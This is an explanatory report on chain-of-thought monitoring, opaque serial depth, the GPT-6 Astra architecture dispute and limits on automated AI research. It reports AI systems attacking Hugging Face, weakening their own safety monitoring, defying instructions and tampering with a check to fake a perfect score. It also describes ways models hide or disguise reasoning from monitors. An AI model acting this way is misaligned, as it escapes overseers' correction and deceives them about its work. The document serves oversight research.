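Most language models use the Transformer architecture and write one token at a time. The model produces each token with a forward pass, which sends numbers up through a stack of layers. A layer can use the results of the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. Results from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only through the token that the model writes and then reads.

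Suppose each of a model's 60 layers can carry out one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, the model needs at least 17 forward passes and must write down intermediate results between them. This limit applies only to steps that must be done in order. A model can add 1,000 numbers in ten steps by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that some problems probably have no such shortcut. Under widely believed conjectures, one of them is planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes.

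A model's chain of thought is the text it writes on the way to an answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that this text offers a unique opportunity for safety, because a monitor, usually another language model, can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They also warned that monitors miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

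OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought can work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Chains of thought have also helped investigators after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, that the chains of thought were one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

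### Doing more before writing

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. The loop adds computation but no weights. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says this makes the design commercially attractive, because developers can get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

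A hypothetical example shows how much an architecture's details affect the number of layers a result can pass through unread. An ordinary 60-layer model can pass a result through 60 layers before it writes a token. If 20 of those layers run four times each and the other 40 run once, the total is 40 + (4 × 20), or 120. If the original model, without the loop, stops writing intermediate tokens and instead feeds its hidden state (the numbers its top layer produces) back into the bottom layer at each step, then after 10,000 steps a result can have passed through 600,000 layers without anyone being able to read any of it.

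The loop doubles the hidden work, and the second change multiplies it by 10,000. Researchers use the terms "latent reasoning" and "neuralese" for reasoning that happens in hidden states. Small experimental models such as Meta's COCONUT already reason this way.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, would make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth. The article said this reduced visibility was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about developers taking the technique further. The online essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the article at length.

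Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He understood from the article that Astra still depended on written reasoning, and his main fear was that OpenAI would scale up the hidden part. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts Kahn spoke to were less concerned about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies could copy and extend the technique.

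Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If GPT-4 had 60 layers, as in the example, Astra's depth would be at most about 120. Hashim noted that Pachocki had not denied that OpenAI used recurrence. Some critics were relieved. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the clarification great news but urged companies to go no further until they had better tools for understanding models.

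Pachocki's choice of measure was important because the number of loops alone can be misleading. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a published looped model, Huginn, in which later tokens can read stored results from earlier ones. Suppose the model makes ten passes per token but has only five storage slots. The sixth pass overwrites the result of the first, so when the next token's first pass reads that slot, it gets a result that has been through six passes. Each further token can add about six more, so a chain across 1,000 tokens could contain about 6,000 passes, even though each token gets only ten. OpenAI has not published Astra's design, but a limit on the depth of the whole computation would rule out very long chains of this kind.

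The comparison with GPT-4 also leaves out Astra's immediate predecessors. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, suggests that those models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced and still fit Pachocki's description.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) listed a decline in monitorability among the most important facts about the release. Monitorability is how well an overseer can use what it observes to detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as misconduct. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives detailed results comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

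The tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, has to answer a question about what it did:

- **Intervention.** The researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to say whether it affected the answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
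- **Outcome.** The researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score multiplies two rates:

score = share of true cases that the monitor flags × share of the other cases that it clears

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

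When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

Some details are more worrying than the averages. In one set of health questions, an opinion attributed to the patient shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion. A reader would have understood every sentence but reached the wrong conclusion about why Astra answered as it did, even when the chain of thought was long. In another test, Astra leaked confidential figures and was easier to catch than Sol, but only because it hid them more clumsily.

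OpenAI also measured how well Astra could control its own reasoning text when told to. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented weak control as reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning probably cannot disguise it. Astra has much stronger control. In one trial, it was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran separate tests.

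| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an instruction about its reasoning text, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed an instruction about its reasoning text (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time with no written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row is the most relevant to hidden reasoning but also the least certain. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the figure. The institute also had limited time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

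When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model sometimes succeeded. However, OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning within ordinary text when a task required it. The limit on forward passes therefore still seems to constrain the model somewhat.

### Was the architecture responsible?

OpenAI says it was not. Korbak, who now works there, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct training on the chain of thought. The company found that Astra's control over its reasoning text rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across several generations of models, this control was strongly correlated with the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning.

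*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this explanation, arguing mainly that the decline is too large to fit the trend. By the essay's estimate, a model of Astra's general ability should have scored five to nine minutes on the UK institute's mathematics test, but Astra scored 30.9. Recurrent depth could account for some of the difference, but so could contaminated test problems or an undisclosed change in training. The essay's author would prefer OpenAI to be wrong, because a company can reverse a change in architecture, but nobody would want to make the model less intelligent.

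Redwood Research thinks greater depth may have contributed significantly but says the cause is unclear. The public evidence does not settle the question because Astra differs from Sol in too many ways. A fairer test would be to train two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, until they perform equally well. If the looped model is then harder to monitor, the architecture is probably responsible.

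None of these accounts says that an automated search found Astra's architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's technique resembles one in a published research paper.

The case still matters for automated search because a search that scores candidates only on performance does not penalize such a design. Suppose one candidate scores 80% and a looped version scores 81% with the same amount of computing. The search keeps the looped version, even if its chain of thought is half as informative. If the score also rewards low running costs, candidates that write fewer tokens gain another advantage. People at OpenAI argued about this trade-off, and Pachocki says the company limited the depth. An automated search would make the trade-off without any such debate, unless someone had included readability in its score or rules.

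### Measuring the hidden work

Engineers need a way to measure hidden reasoning before they can include it in a score or a rule. Counting layers works poorly because engineers can describe the same computation as one complicated layer or several simple ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead borrow a measure from complexity theory. They break the network into elementary operations, each with at most two inputs, and count the operations in the longest chain from input to output.

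Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which makes two steps.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights at the same time (one step), adds the four results in pairs (two steps) and applies the function (one step), which makes four.
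3. The output multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, which makes three.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3, or 9. Adding *n* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *n* steps, so a wider network is only slightly deeper. Doubling both layers to eight neurons would raise the depth to 11.

Different circuits can compute the same function, so the formal definition takes the shallowest one:

depth = minimum, over all permitted circuits, of the longest path from input to output

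The measure allows only circuits whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of weights. Without this condition, a gigantic table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit, and the measure would be meaningless.

**Opaque serial depth** is the length of the longest chain of serial computation between one readable step and the next. In an ordinary language model, every written token is a readable step, so the longest chain is a single forward pass. If the model instead feeds hidden states from one forward pass into the next, the chain continues through all of them.

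Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated them by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum text length:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth | Depth per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

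For the smallest model, the formula is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds only 8 to the depth. In a conventional recurrent network, which passes hidden numbers from each token to the next, the bound rises with every token. A model that stores hidden numbers in a permanent memory and builds on them later has no fixed limit.

A program by the same researchers calculates the bound in seconds, whereas a careful calculation by hand can take hours. The program's results are about 28% too high for the Gemma models. Tests of monitorability require a trained model, but the program requires only the architecture, so an automated search could use it to reject a candidate before training it.

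Results from the researchers' program suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are shallower than ordinary ones. The mixture-of-experts model they tested had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. But it also had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, so part of the difference comes from the number of layers.

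### What counts as a readable step

The result depends heavily on which steps count as readable, and readability has no formal definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge it. The first is to test whether people, or language models in their place, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step alone. The second is to consider what training encouraged. If a model learned to imitate human writing, its text should mean roughly what it appears to mean, as long as later training does not optimize too strongly for other goals.

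Redwood Research turns the second idea into rules that people can apply before training begins. A step is readable only if:

- the model first learned to produce that kind of output by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images;
- the outputs are still tokens with meanings from that early training, with no new symbols or continuous numbers added;
- nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

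Redwood adds that training must not send gradients back through a readable step, because they would adjust the step's output to help the next layer, whether or not a person could still understand it.

These rules are stricter than the earlier account in some respects and more lenient in others.

| What passes from one step to the next | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
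| Ordinary written reasoning | Readable | Readable |
| Text garbled by heavy reinforcement learning | Possibly unreadable | Readable |
| Weighted mixtures of several tokens | Readable | Unreadable |
| Hidden states trained only to be useful | Probably unreadable | Unreadable |

The rule against reinterpreting tokens closes a loophole. An engineer could train one network to translate hidden states into long passages of English, and another to turn the passages back into hidden states. The model would seem to reason in text. But if the translation lost nothing, this would be equivalent to passing the hidden states directly, and the information carried by the English might be unrelated to its apparent meaning. Redwood presents this as a hypothetical design that someone might build to get around the definition. An automated search under pressure to reduce a model's measured depth might also find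 it, just as kernel searches found flaws in their correctness checks.

### How deep current models are

Redwood also allows more powerful elementary operations, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and limits a circuit to 10^26 of them. Under these rules, the depth of Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. The model is the same, so figures from the two methods should not be compared with each other. For a standard Transformer, Redwood's measure is roughly

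depth = layers × (4 log₂ *width* + log₂ *text length* + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. If the 60-layer model in the earlier example has a width of 8,192 and reads up to 131,072 tokens, its depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Looping 20 layers four times raises that to 10,320, and passing hidden states across 10,000 tokens raises the original figure to 51.6 million.

No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this scale, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed one were more than twice as deep. Depth in open models has grown slowly, rising with about the fourth root of the number of weights in use. Redwood calculates that, at past rates of growth in computing, depth would increase by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. A loop that doubles a model's depth therefore adds as much as several years of ordinary growth. The measure clearly separates latent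 reasoning from current designs, but it cannot be used to determine how much of an increase from looping is safe.

Two recent Chinese models are unusually deep for their number of layers. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, most of the depth comes from a repeated balancing calculation on 16 numbers at a time. It runs twice in each of the 61 layers and adds 100 steps each time. The calculation has no learned weights and is too simple to hide any reasoning, so Redwood regards the high depth figure as a flaw in the measure.

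Kimi-K3 is a harder case. It uses a relative of DeltaNet, the architecture whose running memory AI agents tried to improve in the searches described earlier. This memory adds only moderate depth because an equivalent calculation can process many tokens in parallel, but Redwood still finds it somewhat concerning. The agents' scores did not include depth.

### Models that revise a whole text at once

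A text diffusion model starts with noise or blanks and revises the whole passage in several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. If only words pass from one round to the next, each draft counts as readable under both definitions, so the depth is that of a single round.

Readable drafts can still be uninformative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a model that gives the answer as 8 in one draft and 7 in the next. An overseer can see that the answer changed but not why. An ordinary chain of thought often includes the reasons, because the model learned from text in which people wrote down theirs.

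DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, passes both text and continuous hidden numbers between rounds, so Redwood counts it as deep. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, June 2026) argues, in Redwood's summary, that researchers can often work out what these numbers represent by analysing the network's internals. This is a good reason not to treat every hidden state as unreadable. Redwood doubts that such analysis can fully replace written reasoning, and expects it to work less well on larger models. Evidence from one model cannot confirm or refute that prediction. Even if the analysis succeeds, an overseer has to do research to learn what a chain of thought would have shown directly.

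### What a low depth does not guarantee

A model can have a low opaque serial depth and still be hard to monitor, because the measure reflects almost nothing that happens after the first stage of training. Redwood accepted this limitation so that developers could calculate the depth before training a model.

The omission is serious. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that had to track a series of coin flips. A penalty on long reasoning led it to use abbreviations so short that readers could no longer tell what it was reasoning about, though the architecture and its depth stayed the same. The researchers predict this kind of damage when a reward conflicts with the reasoning the task needs, and penalties without that conflict should do less harm.

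Training can also affect a model's written reasoning by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded the chains of thought of several models during reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Small mistakes of this kind may be tolerable, but the company still expects that enough of this grading would damage monitorability.

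Readable text can also be unfaithful, meaning it may not reflect the reasons that produced the answer. Astra's responses to the health questions are an example, and nobody could have predicted them by calculation from the architecture. Researchers can test for one kind of unfaithfulness by paraphrasing the chain of thought and checking whether the model still performs as well. If performance drops, the exact wording may have carried information that readers could not see. Performance can also drop simply because the rewording confuses the model, so the researchers who developed the test first gave the model some practice with paraphrased text. The test would not detect a wrong explanation that was clear and easy to paraphrase.

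Depth limits how long a chain of hidden reasoning can be, but it also doesn't indicate how much a model can do with each pass. Better training can let a model do more in the same number of steps, so a capable model may not need a long chain. The UK institute's figures suggest that when the models work without writing out their reasoning, Astra can solve problems more than eight times as long as Sol can, though it is probably no more than three times as deep.

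### Is written reasoning too fragile to rely on?

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be unable to do its present job within a year, and criticizes OpenAI for relying on it without a promising alternative. The paper also argues that a model could misbehave secretly even on tasks it can't complete without writing. It could write down the innocent parts of its work and do only a short, incriminating step without writing it down.

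The argument is persuasive, and OpenAI's position is similar. Pachocki has written that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". If later models decline as much as Astra did, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The company is studying other methods, including monitors that examine a model's internal activity.

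However, a monitor can be worth keeping even if it misses some things. The notebook argument is strongest when the incriminating step is short. Redwood Research points out that some of the most dangerous projects, such as secretly setting up an unauthorized copy of a model, seem to require long planning and revision. A shallow model would have to put much of that planning into words. It might disguise some of those words, but each disguise gives a monitor another chance to notice something wrong, especially if the monitor can also see the model's actions.

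A deep model would not need to write any of the plan, and its developers might find it hard to switch back. Alex Mallen, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, expects that returning to models that think in natural language would be very costly for a company. A flawed training penalty is probably easier to correct, since developers can remove it and repeat the later stages of training. This difference is a good reason to be more careful with architecture than with most other choices, even for people who expect written reasoning to become less useful anyway.

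## Limits on what automated AI research may change

In automated AI research, AI systems propose, code and test changes to AI systems with little human involvement. An agent doing this work could adopt a deeper, less readable architecture overnight because it scored better. Developers can prevent this by limiting beforehand what the agent may change. Some already do this, mostly to keep their experiments comparable.

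### One editable file

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small public example. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote it so that an AI agent could spend a night improving the training of a small language model on one GPU. The project has three important files:

- **train.py** contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The agent edits this file.
- **prepare.py** contains the data preparation, the time limit and the code that scores the model. It stays the same throughout.
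- **program.md** contains the agent's written instructions. People edit this one.

The agent changes the training file, trains the model for five minutes and reads the score. It keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise restores the previous version. At this pace it runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

The score measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training, and lower is better:

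bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.8 per token and each token covers four bytes. Its score is 2.8/(0.693 × 4), or 1.01. A model with five-byte tokens might have a higher loss of 3.5 per token, but its score is also 1.01 because each prediction covers more text.

Because the scoring code is fixed, scores can be compared across experiments. The fixed training time prevents a model from scoring better just because it trained for longer. Karpathy also wanted the changes to be easy to review, so the agent may edit only one file.

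These limits protect the measurement but hardly restrict the model. Karpathy writes that "Everything is fair game" in the training file, including the architecture and the optimizer. The agent could loop some layers if that improved the score. Looping is harmless in such a small model, but the same rules would allow it in a large one.

The limits also depend on the agent's cooperation. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of online notes on the code, points out that nothing prevents the agent from removing the time limit or changing the scoring function. The notes conclude that written instructions were enough, at least for this setup with Anthropic's Claude. They add that the agent mostly adjusted numerical settings such as learning rates.

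### An agent that rewrites its own code

An agent can also work on itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that edits the program it runs on. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent with one language model and confuse it with another. Their system therefore tests each change instead:

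1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best versions attempt another 140.
4. Any version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

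After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0%. A separate run raised the share solved on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent could now view part of a file instead of the whole file. It also made several attempts at each task and used a language model to choose the best one. These changes are easy to understand, and they also helped when the researchers switched to a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

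The agent could not change its language model, how the system chose parents, or the rules of the archive. Zhang and colleagues fixed the search procedure to save computing power, and they suggest making it editable in future work. They also suggest adding a part that the system cannot modify, which could evaluate and halt the rest.

In a side experiment reported in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues found that one version of the agent earned a perfect score by interfering with a check instead of solving the problem. They credit the archive, which records every change, with letting people catch this quickly. Such behaviour was less common when they hid the checking code from the agent.

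### Why written limits need enforcement

OpenAI has reported similar problems with more capable models. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that went against a written instruction during an automated training-research task. This was one of several incidents that led the company to pause access to the model. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two later cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

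A clearer rule might have helped in the later cases, since the agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but agents also have to remember the rule. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Extra training reduced this weakness, but an agent that works for days still has many chances to forget or misread a rule. File permissions avoid this problem because they work the same way throughout a session.

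Enforcement also has to be fast. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March, OpenAI's system reviewed the work of the company's internal coding agents after each session ended. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that by August the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An autoresearch agent could complete about 12 experiments in that hour. Monitoring can therefore limit the damage from a forbidden change, but preventing the change requires a technical barrier.

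### Limits by part

A developer can declare certain parts off limits. The obvious candidates are the graders, the monitors, and the access controls that determine which files and machines the agent can use, because people rely on these parts to find out whether everything else is working.

To enforce such a limit, the developer can put the evaluator on a separate machine that the agent cannot log in to. The agent submits its training program. The evaluator runs it with its own clock and copy of the test data, and returns only the score. Autoresearch would need this separation to make its limits secure, because its training program imposes the time limit and reports the score.

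In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), agents write GPU kernels and machine-learning programs, and the benchmark's evaluator runs and scores every attempt. The evaluator also checks each kernel and rejects any that contains forbidden code or reuses the reference program's answers.

The agents' instructions need protection too. Tam and colleagues' agents write down lessons from past attempts, and in one version of the system, lessons that had helped became standing rules that appeared in every later prompt. An agent could add a standing rule that conflicts with a limit set by people, even by accident. A developer could avoid this by storing the agent's lessons separately and giving the human rules priority. Banning standing rules written by agents would not have reduced performance much in this study, where they improved the results by an average of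 3.0%, while deleting unused lessons improved them by 4.1%.

Limits on which parts of a system an agent may change are easy to state, but they do not restrict what the agent does to the parts left open. For example, an agent with no access to the grader can still invent a model architecture that hides the model's reasoning.

### Limits by property

A property-based limit lets the agent change a part as long as a measured quantity stays within bounds. The best-developed candidate for that quantity is opaque serial depth, which a search can check before training anything.

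In a hypothetical search, a developer starts from the earlier example of a 60-layer model with 86 steps per layer and sets a cap of 10,000 steps.

| Candidate | Change | Depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 5,160 | 70.0 |
| B | New gates, same depth | 5,160 | 70.9 |
| C | Runs 10 layers twice | 6,020 | 71.3 |
| D | Runs 20 layers three times | 8,600 | 72.1 |
| E | Passes hidden states across 100 tokens | 516,000 | 73.4 |

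Without the cap, the search would keep E. With it, D wins, and the developer gives up 1.3 points.

In the next round the search varies D. If extra loops keep helping, the search will add them until candidates reach 116 layer passes, which gives a depth of 9,976. One more pass would exceed the cap of 10,000. Within a few rounds, nearly all the best candidates could be just below the cap, so a depth the developer intended as a rare maximum would have become normal. The cap should therefore be a depth that the developer would accept in every model.

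The cap should also be an absolute number. If the rule allows each model twice the depth of the previous one, a search that uses the full allowance each time will reach a depth of 41,280, eight times the starting depth, after three generations.

A penalty on depth would reduce the incentive to use all the depth the cap allows. If the developer subtracts one point for every doubling of depth above 5,160, D's score falls to 71.4 and E's to 66.8. D still wins, but further loops now improve a design's score only if they add more points than the penalty removes. A penalty alone is risky because a large enough gain can outweigh it. If E had scored 79 before the penalty, it would have won despite being 100 times as deep as A. A developer could use the penalty to discourage extra depth and the cap to rule out extreme designs.

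The depth calculation can be wrong in either direction. The automatic bound was 28% too high for Google's Gemma models. With the same error, a design with a true depth of 8,000 would be measured at 10,240 and rejected. A search might also find a design that has a low measured depth but hides its reasoning, so people need to control the code that calculates the depth and the definition of a readable step. The developer would also have to test the finished model, since training can make its reasoning unreadable without changing its depth.

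Under a related rule, OpenAI aims not to grade models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and it is improving its internal processes after the accidental breaches described earlier. An automated researcher that designs new rewards would have many more opportunities to make the same mistake. One safeguard would be to remove the chain of thought from the data before any grader receives it.

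### Limits by proof

The Gödel machine needed a proof that each change was beneficial. A proof-based limit on automated AI research is less demanding, because it requires only a proof that a new component meets a specification written by people.

This rule suits GPU kernels well because AI agents can already prove that a fast kernel matches its reference program, apart from rounding errors. The agent must not be able to edit the reference program or the specification, or it could change the requirement to suit its kernel.

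Few other components can be proven correct, because nobody can state exactly what a good optimizer, architecture or grader should produce. A developer who allowed only proven changes would exclude most of what the autoresearch agent is free to change, and would have to give up most AI research.

The rule is more useful for exempting changes from other checks. If a proof covers everything that matters about a kernel, nobody needs to read the kernel's code. A less complete proof, such as the one showing that the Lion optimizer keeps a model's weights within fixed limits, can also help.

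### Limits by review

A review rule would allow a change to take effect only if a person can explain it. The rule needs to define what counts as an explanation, because a reviewer under time pressure may accept any plausible story.

A practical standard would require the reviewer to state what the change does and whether it affects anything people use for oversight. The reviewer would also predict the result of at least one experiment before seeing it, such as how much the score will fall if the change is removed, and would send the change back if the prediction was wrong.

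This standard does not require a complete theory. A rule requiring a mathematical account of why Lion works would have delayed it by eight months. Primer's squared activation function would pass, and so would Lion in its simplified form. Lion's original program of 21 statements would fail, as would VeLO, the large learned optimizer.

Such a rule would also give the agent a reason to simplify its work before submitting it. For Primer and Lion, people had to do the simplifying after the search.

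Some decisions need a review of the whole model as well as the individual changes. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra internally, OpenAI required it to pass an alignment evaluation that could block its use, followed by a period of restricted deployment. Self-improving systems could have a similar check between generations, so that a new version cannot start designing its successor until it passes.

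### Proposals and rules so far

In 2024, a group of international scientists called for a red line barring AI systems from improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, but did not specify what meaningful approval would involve. Clymer, Duan and colleagues tried to make the idea more precise in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), after a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries.

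Their main recommendation applies by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. They define that as the point when giving up AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would.

By then, developers should thoroughly understand the "safety-critical details" of how they train and test their systems and how they establish that the systems are safe. They should also not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Clymer and colleagues worry about sabotage, in which an agent falsifies a safety experiment or puts dangerous material into training data. They also recommend tools to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorized training run.

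This proposal comes close to limiting changes by review, but it does not specify which details are safety-critical. Its list includes training methods, so a new optimizer probably counts, while a proven kernel probably does not. It also leaves open whether a developer must reject a change that nobody understands. The proposal is not binding, and its authors call their thresholds communication tools rather than triggers for action. They also warned in April 2025 that most safety practices take over two years to prepare.

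Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after OpenAI released Astra, focuses on disclosure. It recommends that AI companies:

- report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, with independent verification;
- let outside experts examine the evidence on how well people can monitor those models, about every six months;
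- publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would reassure them, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood notes that developers lose less by abandoning an architecture early in its development. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could give verifiers enough evidence without access to the architecture. A company could also state its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

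The proposal doesn't cap depth, so a company could follow it and still build a very deep model. It also doesn't cover the small models that most searches use. An agent could test thousands of deep designs at 150 million parameters without the company having to report any of them. The company would have to disclose a design only when it scaled it up, when it might already have a strong commercial reason to continue. A cap on depth within the search would apply much earlier.

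Several companies' safety frameworks also cover automated AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists AI self-improvement as one of three areas it tracks, alongside biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the lower threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level the framework requires stronger security. The higher threshold is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI would halt development at that point until it had specified suitable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework, as Clymer and colleagues quote it, addresses the misuse of models that can speed up AI progress.

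These thresholds depend on how much a model can do. They don't specify which parts it may change or how well people must understand the results. A model well below these thresholds could still find an architecture that hides reasoning, since architecture searches have produced new designs with much weaker models for years.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has a similar gap because it does not put any component off limits to automated researchers. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of them, and it lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider.

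### Lost performance and competition

Critics of these limits can argue that the losses add up. In the invented search, the cap lowered performance by 1.3 points in one round. But research builds on earlier results, so the excluded design might have led to better ones, and the gap could widen with each generation. The parts that a developer keeps unchanged may also be the ones that limit the system's progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved faster when each new version could write the next set of changes than when the original agent had to write them all.

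Keeping the evaluator fixed slows progress little, since a search with a corrupted score makes no real progress anyway. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores while its search procedure and tests stayed fixed. Requiring explanations also seems to sacrifice little performance for many architectures. Opaque designs' gains in quick tests often shrank in full ones, and most of Primer's advantage came from two simple changes.

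A cap on depth could reduce efficiency more. If reasoning in hidden states turns out to be much more efficient than reasoning in text, a capped model might need far more computing power to match an uncapped one. No public experiment measures this difference at the scale of the leading models. A developer could estimate it by running the same search with and without the cap on small models, then checking whether the gap grows with model size.

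Competition makes these limits harder to accept. A company that limits its own research may lose customers and staff to one that does not. Whoever cares least about oversight may then lead the field, and the cautious company would have given up its influence without making anyone safer.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that a leading company can accept substantial delays and extra spending for a while. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, so every $100 million of monitored work would need another $20 million. It released Astra about two weeks after announcing the pause. But these were mostly temporary measures taken after a serious incident, and a permanent cap on depth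 would be harder to maintain if a rival ignored it.

Disclosure could reduce that pressure. If each company could see verified figures for the others, it would know whether its own restraint was putting it behind. A shared cap would also be easier to negotiate, because everyone would already use the same measure. A company could still defect, but rivals and governments would find out sooner.

### Unclear boundaries between parts

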